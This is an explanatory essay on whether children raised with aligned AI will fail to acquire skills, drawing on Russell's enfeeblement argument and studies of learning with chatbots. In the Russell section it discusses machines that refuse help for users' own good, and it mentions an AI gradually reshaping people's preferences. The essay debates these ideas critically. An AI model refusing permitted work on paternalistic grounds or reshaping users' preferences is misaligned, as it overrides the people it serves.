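# Children raised with aligned AI and the passing on of human skills

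## How skills pass between generations, and what aligned AI changes

People learn nearly everything they can do from other people, usually older ones. If one generation does not learn a skill, such as reading, setting a broken leg or arguing a case in court, then within a lifetime nobody alive will have it, even if books still describe it. Until recently, adults had little choice about teaching the young, because no one else was going to do the work. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes that, because it can write, calculate, plan and explain, often better than the adults around a child. Nobody yet knows what children who grow up with it will be able to do by themselves.

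Suppose everyone has *aligned AI*, meaning AI that reliably does what the people it serves want, and that this AI does most tasks better than people do. (People disagree about whether an AI used by a six-year-old should follow the child's wishes or the parents'.) Even then, people may gradually lose competence and self-direction as machines take over tasks and decisions. Some writers on AI call this loss *enfeeblement*.

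### What passes from one person to another

*Skill transmission* is the passing of a skill from people who have it to younger people, who then have it themselves. For example, a parent ties a child's shoelaces every morning and at some point stops. The child fumbles for a few weeks and then can tie them. If someone else always tied the child's shoes, the child wouldn't learn how.

In *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky to describe how skills are passed on. An expert helps the learner with tasks that are slightly too hard to do alone, and withdraws the help as the learner grows more independent. The researchers also describe a second route, in which AI stays on as a permanent support and the learner's independence shows in how deliberately he or she uses it. They conjecture that a complete medical education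 needs both. The two routes might produce equally good work on an ordinary day, but they would differ in *unaided performance*, which is what a learner can do without the AI.

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that nobody can write down completely, and people learn it by working beside someone who has it. A junior doctor can read a list of warning signs in a textbook, but learns which patients to worry about by working on a ward beside an older doctor who can already tell. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalls in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019) that his father taught him the rules of chess but no method for choosing which lines of play were worth thinking about. Russell believes people pick this up without effort, so perhaps not all unwritten know-how has to be learned beside an expert.

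An AI model can absorb tacit knowledge from records of experts at work. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond in which an AI system captured the tacit knowledge of a firm's most productive agents and supplied it to newer workers, who benefited from it sooner than they would have through experience alone. Beginners can therefore use an expert's know-how while they work with the AI, but they may or may not learn it themselves.

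*Cumulative culture* is knowledge that people build up over generations and that no one person could have invented. A good example is the theory of rational choice, whose history Russell (2022) sketches in *If We Succeed*. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty by proposing that one should average the values of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. In the eighteenth, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money as the measure of value with an inner quantity, utility. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules (for example, whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C) behaves as if maximizing expected utility. An economics student now learns in a few weeks what took more than two thousand years to develop. But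 each addition needed somebody who had already learned the earlier ones, and a population can also lose knowledge, as some anthropologists believe happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut the island off.

### Losing a skill and never having had it

Medical educators have precise terms for what can go wrong. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) defines *deskilling* as the loss of skills a person had already acquired, and *never-skilling* as a failure to develop essential competencies at all. In the sense that matters for children, deskilling comes from disuse, and never-skilling happens because a machine did the work during the years when the person would have been learning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms, along with "mis-skilling" (learning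 something wrong from a faulty AI), and Ke and colleagues with developing the idea of never-skilling for medical education. Mis-skilling plays a smaller part in what follows because it depends on the AI making mistakes.

Tsim and colleagues relay a case that shows what never-skilling might look like from outside. A second-year resident, a doctor still in specialist training, hands in an AI-generated patient note that is flawless in structure and detail, but struggles to explain the reasoning behind it. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, reports an explanation proposed by Nan Liu's group at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore. The AI supplies answers, so the trainee never has to develop clinical reasoning. The trainee also doesn't learn when to trust the AI and when to check it, and loses the habit of stepping back to notice uncertainty, which might have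 prompted a check.

Deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling, because researchers can compare people's performance before and after they started using AI. Cottingham mentions a much-cited study in which endoscopists found slightly fewer adenomas, a kind of growth that can turn cancerous, after a period of working with AI than before it. Someone who never had a skill shows no decline, so to detect never-skilling, researchers have to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it. If every child has AI, there will eventually be nobody left in the second group. In medicine there is little evidence so far either way; Cottingham writes that several papers warn of these risks but few data exist. The better tests come from trials in which students practice with AI and then work without it.

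The line between the two terms is also less clear than the definitions suggest. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that expertise is uneven, and that a doctor with decades of practice may have little or no mental picture of a rare illness. Such a doctor could still be never-skilled in that part of the job. Children could have much wider gaps, since they start with none of the skills in question.

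For this reason, several writers expect the loss of skills to arrive late. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) says the first generation of doctors to work with AI is less likely to lose its skills than later ones. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of software that reads heart traces, worried about juniors "born into that system". Nobody has tested these expectations, because the later generations don't exist yet.

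For example, three generations of a family might each dispute a landlord's decision to keep part of a deposit. The grandmother reads the lease, works out which clause helps her, and writes a one-page letter. She can do this because teachers marked her essays and her first boss sent her letters back. Her son learned the same skills at school, but has let an AI assistant handle such letters since he was about thirty. His letters are better than hers. Without the assistant he would be slow and irritable, but he would still recognize a weak argument. His daughter has had an assistant since before she could read. She tells it what she wants and it writes an excellent letter, but she has never spent an hour reading a lease and discovered that she had no case.

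The family's letters have improved with each generation, but the son is deskilled, meaning he writes worse without help than he once did, and the daughter is never-skilled, meaning she never learned to write without help. Unlike the son, she had no skill to give up and never agreed to depend on AI, which raises the question of who may accept that dependence on a child's behalf. The grandmother could still teach the girl to write that letter, and the son might be able to, though badly. When the girl has children of her own, no one in the family will be able to teach them, although the AI could if someone asked it to.

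### Russell's argument

Russell sets out the general form of this worry in the last pages of *Human Compatible*, beginning with E. M. Forster's 1909 short story "The Machine Stops". In the story, humanity lives underground and a vast Machine meets its every need. People grow more dependent on the Machine and understand it less. Engineering gives way to ritual, and when the Machine slowly breaks down, nobody can repair it. Parents in the story still teach their children. In a passage that HiLobrow reprints in *The Machine Stops (6)*, the hero's mother recalls teaching him as a little boy "the use of his stops and buttons" and giving him his first lessons in the Book.

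Russell estimates that the more than a hundred billion people who have ever lived have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. The effort was necessary because civilization could continue only if new people rebuilt it in their own minds. Writing made this easier, but a book on bridges is still no use until somebody reads and understands it.

Machines that can use knowledge as well as store it remove the need to teach it to people. A capable enough system can store engineering knowledge and use it to build a bridge, so a civilization could in principle run without anyone in it understanding how. Russell argues that the practical incentive to pass civilization on then disappears, and that this will be very hard to reverse. People would become passengers on an endless cruise, and the trillion years of learning would in a real sense be lost.

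The argument depends heavily on its last step, which isn't obvious and which the book covers in one sentence. A language may be lost when its last speaker dies, but here the machines would still hold all the knowledge and would presumably be patient teachers. Russell gives more of a reason in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He argues that societies reward learning with grades, honors and Nobel Prizes mostly because they need competent people, and that when the need goes, the rewards may decay "very rapidly". People would then lack the motive to learn, along with the schools and customs that supply it. This is a more modest claim than the loss of a trillion years of knowledge, and I think a more believable one. The granddaughter could ask her AI to teach her to reason about a lease, but she would have to want to work hard for several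 years to gain an ability she has never had and doesn't miss.

Russell accepts, up to a point, that well-designed machines would not let things get this far. He wants to build AI whose only purpose is to realize human preferences, which include not becoming helpless in the long run. Such a machine would sometimes refuse to help, much as a parent eventually refuses to tie a child's shoelaces. In his words, "machines will say no". But people are shortsighted and lazy, he argues, and may overrule them. According to the 2022 essay, exertion is tiring, so people may design systems "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be", which starts a slippery slope toward helplessness.

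This reply seems strong to me. A parent's refusal to tie a child's shoelaces works because the child has no one else to turn to and, as Russell remarks, cannot switch the parent off. An adult whose assistant declines to write a letter because writing it himself would be good for his character can switch the assistant off or get another one that will write it.

Russell also thinks that each of these choices can be sensible on its own. Years of hard study to learn what machines already know may look pointless to any one person, but if everyone reasons that way, humanity loses its autonomy. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, the economists' term for people ruining a shared resource because each of them gains by using it. The label partly fits. One more person who can't follow an argument does harm everyone else, for example by depriving them of a possible teacher or a voter able to check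 what the machines are doing. But much of the loss falls on the person who skipped the learning, and that is ordinary shortsightedness. With children, the loss does fall on someone else, because the parent avoids a struggle over homework and the child goes without the skill.

Because Russell locates the weakness in people, he proposes a cultural remedy rather than a technical one. He wants a movement to turn people's ideals toward autonomy and ability and away from dependency, something like a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. He admits that this means engineering human preferences on a global scale, and that people might need superintelligent machines to help them do it. Relying on that help would sit awkwardly with the goal of reducing dependence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says he has no solution, but he suggests decades of research and educational reform, especially in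 work like child care, where he expects people to keep a role because they share the experience of being human.

By February 2026, Russell thought he could see a backlash starting among the young. He said that taking over all of someone's cognitive functions makes that person "less than a human being", and that young people do not want it (Katie Forster, 2026, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). This is one man's impression, given in an interview at a summit. It also concerns people who mostly learned to read and reason before AI assistants became good, so it is weak evidence of how those born later will feel.

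### Whether curiosity would be enough

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, doubted that learning would stop. He said that people already learn plenty of things out of curiosity that are no use in their jobs, and that AI could make education far more entertaining. But he also expected people to hand almost all decisions to machines within a couple of generations, because the practical benefits would be so large. After that, he thought, people might stop going to school and do whatever they found most fulfilling.

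Russell answered that how curious humans are depends on their situation. Children who somehow survive alone in the wild do not write poetry or try to learn physics. He said that scientific curiosity emerged over thousands of years of culture, as did everyone's idea of a fulfilling life. He also said that people are so malleable that they can come to accept almost anything, and cited Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, in which clones raised for their organs accept that purpose.

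The example of the wild children doesn't show as much as Russell needs it to. Those children lacked language and human company altogether, whereas a child with aligned AI would have stories, conversation and an answer to every question. The example supports the claim that curiosity depends on culture, but not that it depends on necessity, and a culture could go on prizing knowledge after it had stopped needing any. Wiblin's side has a gap too. Curiosity gets people to ask questions, but a machine that answers every question at once may satisfy a child's curiosity without the child learning to work anything out. The granddaughter, for example, may be very curious about why the landlord kept the money, but she can find out just by asking.

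### Why suppose that the AI is aligned

Most writing about danger from advanced AI concerns machines that pursue the wrong goals or escape control. If children grew up helpless in a world with such machines, it would be natural to suspect that the machines had deceived people, taught them badly, or kept them dependent on purpose. Assuming that AI is aligned rules out these causes, so any remaining loss of skill must come from people asking for help and getting it.

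Russell does nearly the same in the 2022 essay. He supposes that researchers have overcome the technical obstacles to beneficial AI, and argues that humanity would still not necessarily be "home free". One future he still fears is a race of lotus eaters, progressively enfeebled as machines manage everything. This departs a little from his assumption, because his slightly-too-helpful machines no longer serve people's long-term preferences. They would still count as aligned in the plainer sense of doing what their users ask, and much of the disagreement about children comes from the difference between these two senses.

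The assumption also weakens the case for worrying. Forster's people die because the Machine stops. If the machines never stop, the most practical reason for keeping old skills disappears, and *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* notes that as AI becomes more reliable, it will matter less whether doctors have the skills of earlier generations. That may well be right for reading heart traces. It is harder to accept for the ability to decide what one wants, because aligned AI depends on somebody having that ability. Wiblin raised this point in his introduction to the interview when he asked how children who never have to do anything will become sharp and informed enough to work out what they want the AI to do.

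For a very young child there may be no settled answer. Russell observes in the essay that newborns lack the rich preferences of adults, and that people seem to absorb preferences partly from the behavior they see around them. He asks whether a machine should serve the person as they are now or as they will be years later, and warns that it might gradually shape someone's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Unlike an adult, whose habits and ambitions formed before the AI came, the granddaughter will form hers with the assistant already present.

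## What happens to learning when AI does the work

An AI assistant that is present while a child's preferences form is also there while she learns to read, write and count. Suppose a ten-year-old has to work out 5/6 − 1/3 for homework. She subtracts the top numbers, then the bottom numbers, and writes 4/3. She may notice that this can't be right, because the answer is larger than the number she started with. If not, her teacher marks it wrong the next day and shows her how to turn the third into two sixths. A week later she meets a similar problem and has to recall the method. After a month or two she can subtract fractions, and she has a fair idea which kinds she still gets wrong.

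Now suppose she types the problem into an AI assistant and gets back 1/2. She hasn't tried the problem herself, so she makes no mistake that would show her or her teacher her wrong idea about subtracting the bottom numbers, and she keeps that idea. A week later she has no method to remember. Because the homework went smoothly, she also has no reason to think she can't do fractions.

### How practice becomes skill

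Psychologists have tested most of these steps separately, and *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood* (Wei and Zhou, 2026) draws on the main findings. The *generation effect*, which has held up across hundreds of studies, is that people remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. *Retrieval practice*, or recalling something from memory, makes it easier to recall the next time. *Desirable difficulties* make practice slower and more frustrating but improve retention. A child can't easily notice these benefits while she is practicing, so an evening spent copying correct answers to fraction problems can seem more productive to her than one spent working them out and making mistakes.

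According to Cottingham, Yuhe Ke, Nan Liu and colleagues think three processes lead to never-skilling in medical trainees: *competency acquisition failure* (the skill doesn't form), *calibration deficit* (misjudged trust in the AI) and *metacognitive erosion* (weaker monitoring of one's own reasoning). All three could happen to the girl with the fractions. To see whether 1/2 is a sensible answer, she would need a rough sense of how big 5/6 and 1/3 are, which she would have picked up by subtracting fractions herself.

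If the AI is nearly always right, a child who can't subtract fractions and doesn't know it will rarely be hurt by misplaced trust in the AI. But she still can't subtract fractions, and the more reliable the AI is, the less likely she is to find out.

Ke and colleagues write that there is no direct evidence of this from medical training, and that they rely on learning theory and early results from other fields, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. Part of that theory also supports helping beginners early. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes one of its supports, the *expertise reversal effect*, in which guidance that helps a beginner can become useless or distracting once the beginner has built up a mental picture of the subject. Beginners therefore need more help than experts do, and a rule that children should struggle alone first and get help later would be backwards.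 The value of the help depends on whether the child has to think about it. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, reports that Ke and colleagues separate "answer delivery" from a "learning mode" that prompts reflection. Someone who reads a worked example in order to solve the next problem herself is in learning mode, even though the example contains a complete answer.

Quinn also mentions a review of AI that helps dental students find tooth decay on X-rays. The students found somewhat more decay with it, but the reviewers saw little evidence of lasting learning.

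### Why the youngest might lose the most

Wei and Zhou have built a mathematical model of how delegating work to AI affects a child over her whole childhood. In each period, she decides how much effort to make, how much work to give the AI and how much to check. Over the years she accumulates knowledge, discipline and judgment. The model distinguishes *process-preserving* use, in which she still does enough of the thinking for these to grow, from *process-replacing* use, in which she doesn't, though her homework may look the same in both cases.

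The child in the model is also *present-biased*, which means that she counts tonight's effort in full but discounts everything later by an extra factor. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is 0.6 and that Thursday's fraction homework will cause her 10 units of boredom and bring her 15 units of benefit later in life. On Monday both are still in the future, so she discounts them to 6 and 9 and sincerely means to do the homework. On Thursday the boredom counts as 10 and the benefit still counts as only 9, so she asks the AI, even though her view of whether fractions are worth learning hasn't changed.

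Wei and Zhou prove, as their main result, that under process-replacing use, the gap between what a child could have learned to do and what she can do is the sum of two parts. One is the discipline she didn't build because she didn't stick at the work. The other is a cascade through later lessons, since a child who can't handle fractions will struggle with algebra, and then with whatever needs algebra. Delegation does the most harm at the youngest ages, because young minds are more plastic and more of the curriculum still lies ahead. The loss also depends on what Wei and Zhou call *governance*, meaning the rules, attention and design choices of homes and schools that keep a child doing the thinking. Under certain conditions, there is a threshold of governance above which access to AI leaves the child better off and below which it leaves her worse off. This threshold rises as AI becomes more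 capable.

These results are not evidence that children are losing anything, because Wei and Zhou derive them from assumptions, such as falling plasticity. The part about the curriculum is easier to accept, since a ten-year-old has more mathematics left to learn than a seventeen-year-old. The rising threshold is the most worrying result for a world with very capable AI, because parents and teachers would have to supervise more just as they got used to supervising less. Wei and Zhou also take the level of adult supervision as given, but parents who let an assistant write their letters may not insist that a child write her own.

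### Good practice, bad exams

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial on this question. Nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practiced mathematics. Some used a plain chat version of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, others used a version instructed to protect learning by giving hints, and a comparison group had no AI. All the students later took an exam without AI.

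During practice, students with plain GPT-4 earned grades 48% higher than the comparison group, which had no AI, and students with the hint-giving version earned grades 127% higher. In the exam, the plain GPT-4 group did 17% worse than the comparison group. These figures are relative, so if the comparison group averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the plain GPT-4 group would have averaged about 50. The hints largely removed the harm, and students who had them in practice scored about the same as the comparison group.

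Bastani and colleagues concluded that students with plain GPT-4 tried to use it as a "crutch" during practice. The hint group earned practice grades more than twice as high as the comparison group's, but did only about as well in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have wrongly thought that both AI groups were learning much more than the comparison group. Many schools grade homework, which is also practice, so those grades could mislead teachers in the same way.

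Unlike trials in which researchers hand out AI, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines what students do with it on their own. It uses ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that serves more than four million students a year. Nobody assigned these students to use AI or not, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and get the answer in seconds, but a graph problem can't be pasted because it requires reading a plot and moving things around inside ALEKS. If students had simply become quicker at mathematics, they should have sped up on both.

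Students from middle school through college sped up on word problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The researchers modeled the average logarithm of the time students spent on a topic in a given quarter as the sum of a constant for the topic, a constant for the quarter and, for word problems only, a slope β multiplied by the number of quarters since the release. For college students, β was −0.0284, which means that time on word problems fell by about 2.8% each quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The total fall was 31.3% for high school students and 9.0% for middle school students. The researchers detected no change among fifth graders, who are about ten.

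Students who spend less time on problems may still learn as much, so Rismanchian and colleagues also looked at a test that more than 400 American colleges and universities use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. After ChatGPT appeared, students got faster at word problems at home but not under supervision. To measure what students had retained, the researchers used questions that the software assigns at random, regardless of how well the student is doing. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% at home.

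A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer means a smaller percentage fall in correct answers. If three students in four used to get a question right, the odds were 3 to 1. Cutting them by a quarter gives 2.25 to 1, so about 69% now get it right instead of 75%. The estimate, based on 6,698 answers, is also imprecise, and the true fall in odds could be as small as 2% or as large as 44%.

The opposite movements at home and under supervision are hard to explain without chatbots. A change in the curriculum or a weaker intake of students would presumably have shown up in both places. But the researchers never saw anyone use AI, and they measured study times and tested knowledge in different groups of students, so they can't show that any particular student copied answers and later failed. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there.

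The obvious explanation for the age pattern, also given in the paper, is that older students do more work alone, with less supervision and freer access to technology. Fifth graders may have been safe mainly because adults were supervising them. If so, the age group that loses the most in Wei and Zhou's model had used chatbots the least by 2025, and the ALEKS records can't show what would happen if younger children used them more. The records also contain no supervised test of what younger children retained, because the placement test is for people starting college.

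### Giving up sooner

GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes, so bad answers might have caused part of the harm in the Turkish trial. Aligned and capable AI wouldn't cause that part. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ruled out bad answers by giving the assistant, GPT-5, the correct solution to every problem in advance. Their participants were American adults recruited and paid online, so the results are about people who had already been through school.

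In one experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, from simple ones like the ten-year-old's homework up to problems with three steps. Some had an AI assistant in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. People who had used the assistant got 57% of these right and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout got 74% right and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for skipping and pay didn't depend on the score, so the researchers treat skipping as a measure of persistence.

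Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this experiment. They excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. They dropped 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so they probably left more weak students in the AI group. They then repeated the experiment with 667 new people, testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with the AI group getting 71% right and the others 77%. Chance would not easily explain that gap, but it could explain the difference in skipping (10% against 7%). In a third experiment, with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance test, people who had used AI got 76% right, against 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, against 1%.

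The best estimate for fractions is a loss of about six points, and the evidence that people gave up sooner is mixed. The evidence is stronger when people are grouped by how they used the assistant. In the repeated fraction experiment, 61% of those who had the assistant said they mostly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group, and people who ignored the assistant solved 89%. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with, though all the groups had done about equally well on the easy fractions at the start.

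Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why getting answers from AI might make people less persistent. When a machine solves a problem in two seconds, people may come to expect problems to take less time, so that five minutes of ordinary effort feels unreasonable. Each time they ask, this shift grows, and so does the temptation to ask again. The other reason is that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of, so they quit problems they could have solved. Both are conjectures that the experiments didn't test. They matter more for children than for adults, because adults who quit a fraction problem online have solved one before, while children may not have.

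A simpler explanation is that someone who copies 12 answers has missed 12 chances to practice, and will do worse on the thirteenth problem even if their character hasn't changed. They may also be annoyed at losing the AI. To allow for that, the researchers gave the comparison groups in the later experiments a sidebar of test-taking tips that also disappeared, but losing it was probably less annoying than losing GPT-5. All of this happened within 15 minutes, with the test immediately afterwards, and nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next morning.

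### What learners ask the AI for

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) watched learners more closely, although theirs were also adults. They had 52 programmers, most aged 25 to 35, complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI. The programmers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to The Next Web. The AI group wasn't reliably faster either, since some of them spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask.

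The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is probably why they learned more. The same thing happened to the girl when she wrote 4/3.

Shen and Tamkin also went through the screen recordings and sorted the programmers who had AI by how they used it.

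| How they used the AI | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
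| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the exact scores don't mean much. But the lowest scorers were also the slowest, and they spent their time getting the AI to repair things they didn't understand. The two people at the bottom of the table started like the four at the top, by getting the AI to write the code, but then went back to find out how it worked. Theirs was the only way of using AI that led to a score much above the 67% that programmers got without it.

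In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These were paid adults who had agreed to the rules, and the researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings before they could trust their comparison group. A school that asks teenagers to do their homework without AI has far fewer ways to enforce that rule.

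One recent trial found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it in a supervised room, some with ordinary AI tools and some without. The students with AI scored higher on a test taken alone immediately afterwards, and they kept a smaller lead a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking things up, and they said they found learning more enjoyable. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

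This is good evidence against the view that using AI always leaves people knowing less, and it includes a delayed test, which the experiments with fractions and with Trio lacked. The AI also replaced different work than in those experiments. In the fraction experiments, it did what the test would measure, whereas here the test was about the topic and the AI took over some of the writing, which left more time for the topic. Students who write less get less practice at writing, and a test about the topic wouldn't measure that. Sometimes losing that kind of practice is worth it, as with a calculator in a physics lesson. For the granddaughter in the earlier example, the skills in question were writing the letter and working out whether she had a case, and the AI did both.

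On this evidence, what learners ask for seems to matter more than whether they have AI. That is encouraging if people can choose to ask for explanations, and some trials of purpose-built tutors suggest that software can push them to do so. But 61% of the adults in the fraction experiment asked directly for the answers, even though they had nothing to gain from a high score. Children may have more reason to do the same, because they have grades to earn and are often short of time.

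### When the teacher uses it

Children can also lose out from AI that they don't use themselves. In spring 2025, Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, ran another experiment with colleagues in a chain of private schools in Turkey. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes the resulting paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, published in June 2026. The researchers randomly gave some of 193 teachers an AI assistant tailored to the national curriculum and followed the teachers' more than 2,800 middle and high school students for ten weeks. Teachers used the assistant mostly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

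Students whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. The drop was modest, but larger where the teacher had already been a heavy user of AI. Average achievement on outside exams didn't change, but both achievement and confidence fell among students of the weaker teachers (those whose classes had lower marks before the experiment).

Sungu suspects that strong teachers rewrite what the AI gives them while weak ones hand it out unchanged, and that material without a teacher's own voice is duller. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't observe lessons or examine the materials. Teachers without the new assistant could use any other AI, so the trial compared the assistant with whatever teachers were already doing. Sungu thinks the trial may therefore understate the harm.

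If the result holds up, teachers' use of AI also affects how skills are passed on. Bored students of strong teachers still learned as much as before. But the weaker teachers, who most needed practice in planning lessons, seem to have lost the most by handing that work to AI, and their students seem to have learned less as a result. Preparing a lesson on fractions, for example, is one way a teacher finds out what she doesn't understand about them.

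### AI use and PISA scores

Much of the public argument about AI and schools relies on PISA, the test the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives 15-year-olds every few years. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 round. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports that students who used chatbots to summarize texts, research new topics or draft written assignments scored about 20 points lower in science than students who didn't. By the OECD's rule of thumb, 20 points is about a year of schooling.

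The pattern has exceptions. In Thailand and Macao, students who used AI to draft assignments every week or every day scored more than 20 points above their classmates. Across OECD countries, students who used chatbots once or twice a week "to help me learn" did about as well as students who never used them for that. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* also reports that frequent users who had learned at school to judge the quality of AI's answers scored slightly higher than students who rarely or never used AI. But richer students were more likely to have had such lessons, which may explain part of the difference.

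PISA surveys students about their habits and tests them at about the same time, so it can't show whether the habits or the scores came first. As Schleicher notes, struggling students may be more likely to turn to AI. A student who finds chemistry baffling has a stronger reason to let a chatbot write the lab report than one who finds it easy, and their scores would have differed even without chatbots.

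A rough calculation also suggests that AI didn't cause the whole gap. If AI had lowered each user's score by 20 points, and half of all students were users, average science scores should have fallen by about 10 points since the 2022 round, which took place before ChatGPT came out. Across the OECD, they fell by 3. Something else might have offset the rest of the drop, but education ministers would probably have reported an effect that large.

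PISA reading scores look worse. They fell by 28 points across the OECD in ten years, including 14 points since 2022. Roughly half of the decline therefore came before chatbots were widely available, and the rest may not be due to them either. PIRLS, a separate reading test, assessed children of nine and ten in 2016 and 2021, and many of them were old enough for PISA a few years later. Schleicher reports that most of the fall in PISA reading had already shown up in PIRLS, when the students were in primary school and had no chatbots to use. He considers screens, less reading for pleasure, absence from school and the pandemic as possible causes, but doesn't settle on any of them.

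The older decline still matters, because a child who already finds it hard to get through two pages has more reason than her parents did to ask for a summary, and so less chance to improve. Instances of students rushing through a text and getting the answer wrong nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. Students did worst on long passages that required them to combine several pieces of information.

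### Nobody has followed the children

*Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), from the American research institute Brookings, argues that the usual terms for how AI might affect thinking fit children badly. "Cognitive offloading" means handing a mental task to a tool, such as a shopping list, that the person can normally manage without. "Cognitive decline" usually means the losses of old age. Neither term fits a child who relies on AI from the start, because she has not yet developed the skill she would be handing over or losing. The paper proposes "cognitive stunting" for the possibility that her thinking fails to develop fully because she has had too few occasions to make an effort, much as a child who lacks protein or iron may fail to grow.

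This is broader than never-skilling, which concerns particular skills such as reading an X-ray, and it is much harder to demonstrate. All the studies above measured a specific ability, like subtracting fractions or fixing code, and none showed that using AI makes people worse at thinking in general. The comparison to growth also assumes that a child needs effort as she needs protein, no matter what the effort goes into. That may be true, but then an hour spent arguing with an AI about dinosaurs might help her as much as an hour of fractions.

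The practical side of the proposal is stronger. American pediatricians have measured children against age-based norms for height and weight since 1977, and a child who falls far below them gets a closer look. Brookings wants something similar for thinking, perhaps using the standard tests of memory and reasoning that American doctors and researchers already have. It notes that there is currently no systematic way to tell which AI products or uses put children's development at risk. Such a measure would need norms from children who grew up before chatbots. If testers keep updating the norms using children currently in school, a loss that affects every child won't show up, because the norms will fall along with the scores.

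The existing studies are also very short compared with a childhood. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before their last test, and the Turkish mathematics trial lasted one semester. The ALEKS records cover almost three years in which chatbots were available, but they compare successive groups of students and don't track anyone as they grow up. None of the trials gave AI to children of primary school age. No study could yet have followed children from early use of AI into adulthood, since ChatGPT is only four years old. It is therefore unknown whether small losses in practice add up over the years, level off, or disappear once a young person needs the skill and sets out to learn it.

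Wei and Zhou point out that the children who started kindergarten in the autumn after chatbots arrived will reach the labor market in about 2040. Five-year-olds who enrolled in a study today would turn eighteen in 2039. The researchers would need to find several hundred families willing to keep a child away from AI for 13 years. Judging by the programmers, they would also need to check that the families had done so.

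## When AI tutoring leaves students more capable

Few families will keep a child away from AI for 13 years, so it matters a lot whether AI can get children to practice instead of doing the work for them. The ten-year-old who wrote 4/3 as the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 could have shown it to a tutoring program, which might have asked her whether 4/3 is bigger or smaller than 5/6. In several trials, students who worked with programs like this learned more than students who didn't. In other trials, they learned about as much or seemed to learn less.

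### How a tutor works

A good tutor, human or AI, starts by finding the error. The girl is treating each fraction as two separate numbers, so she needs different help from someone who had only miscounted. The tutor then gives the smallest hint that will let her continue. Asking her to compare 4/3 with 5/6 may be enough, and if it isn't, the tutor can ask how many sixths make a third. She then redoes the subtraction herself. She gets less help with the next problem, and after a few correct answers she gets none.

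Software has done some of a tutor's work for decades. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) explains that older programs could adjust the pace and order of problems but could only display hints written in advance. A large language model can respond to whatever the child types, including mistakes no programmer expected. Each exchange costs almost nothing, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year.

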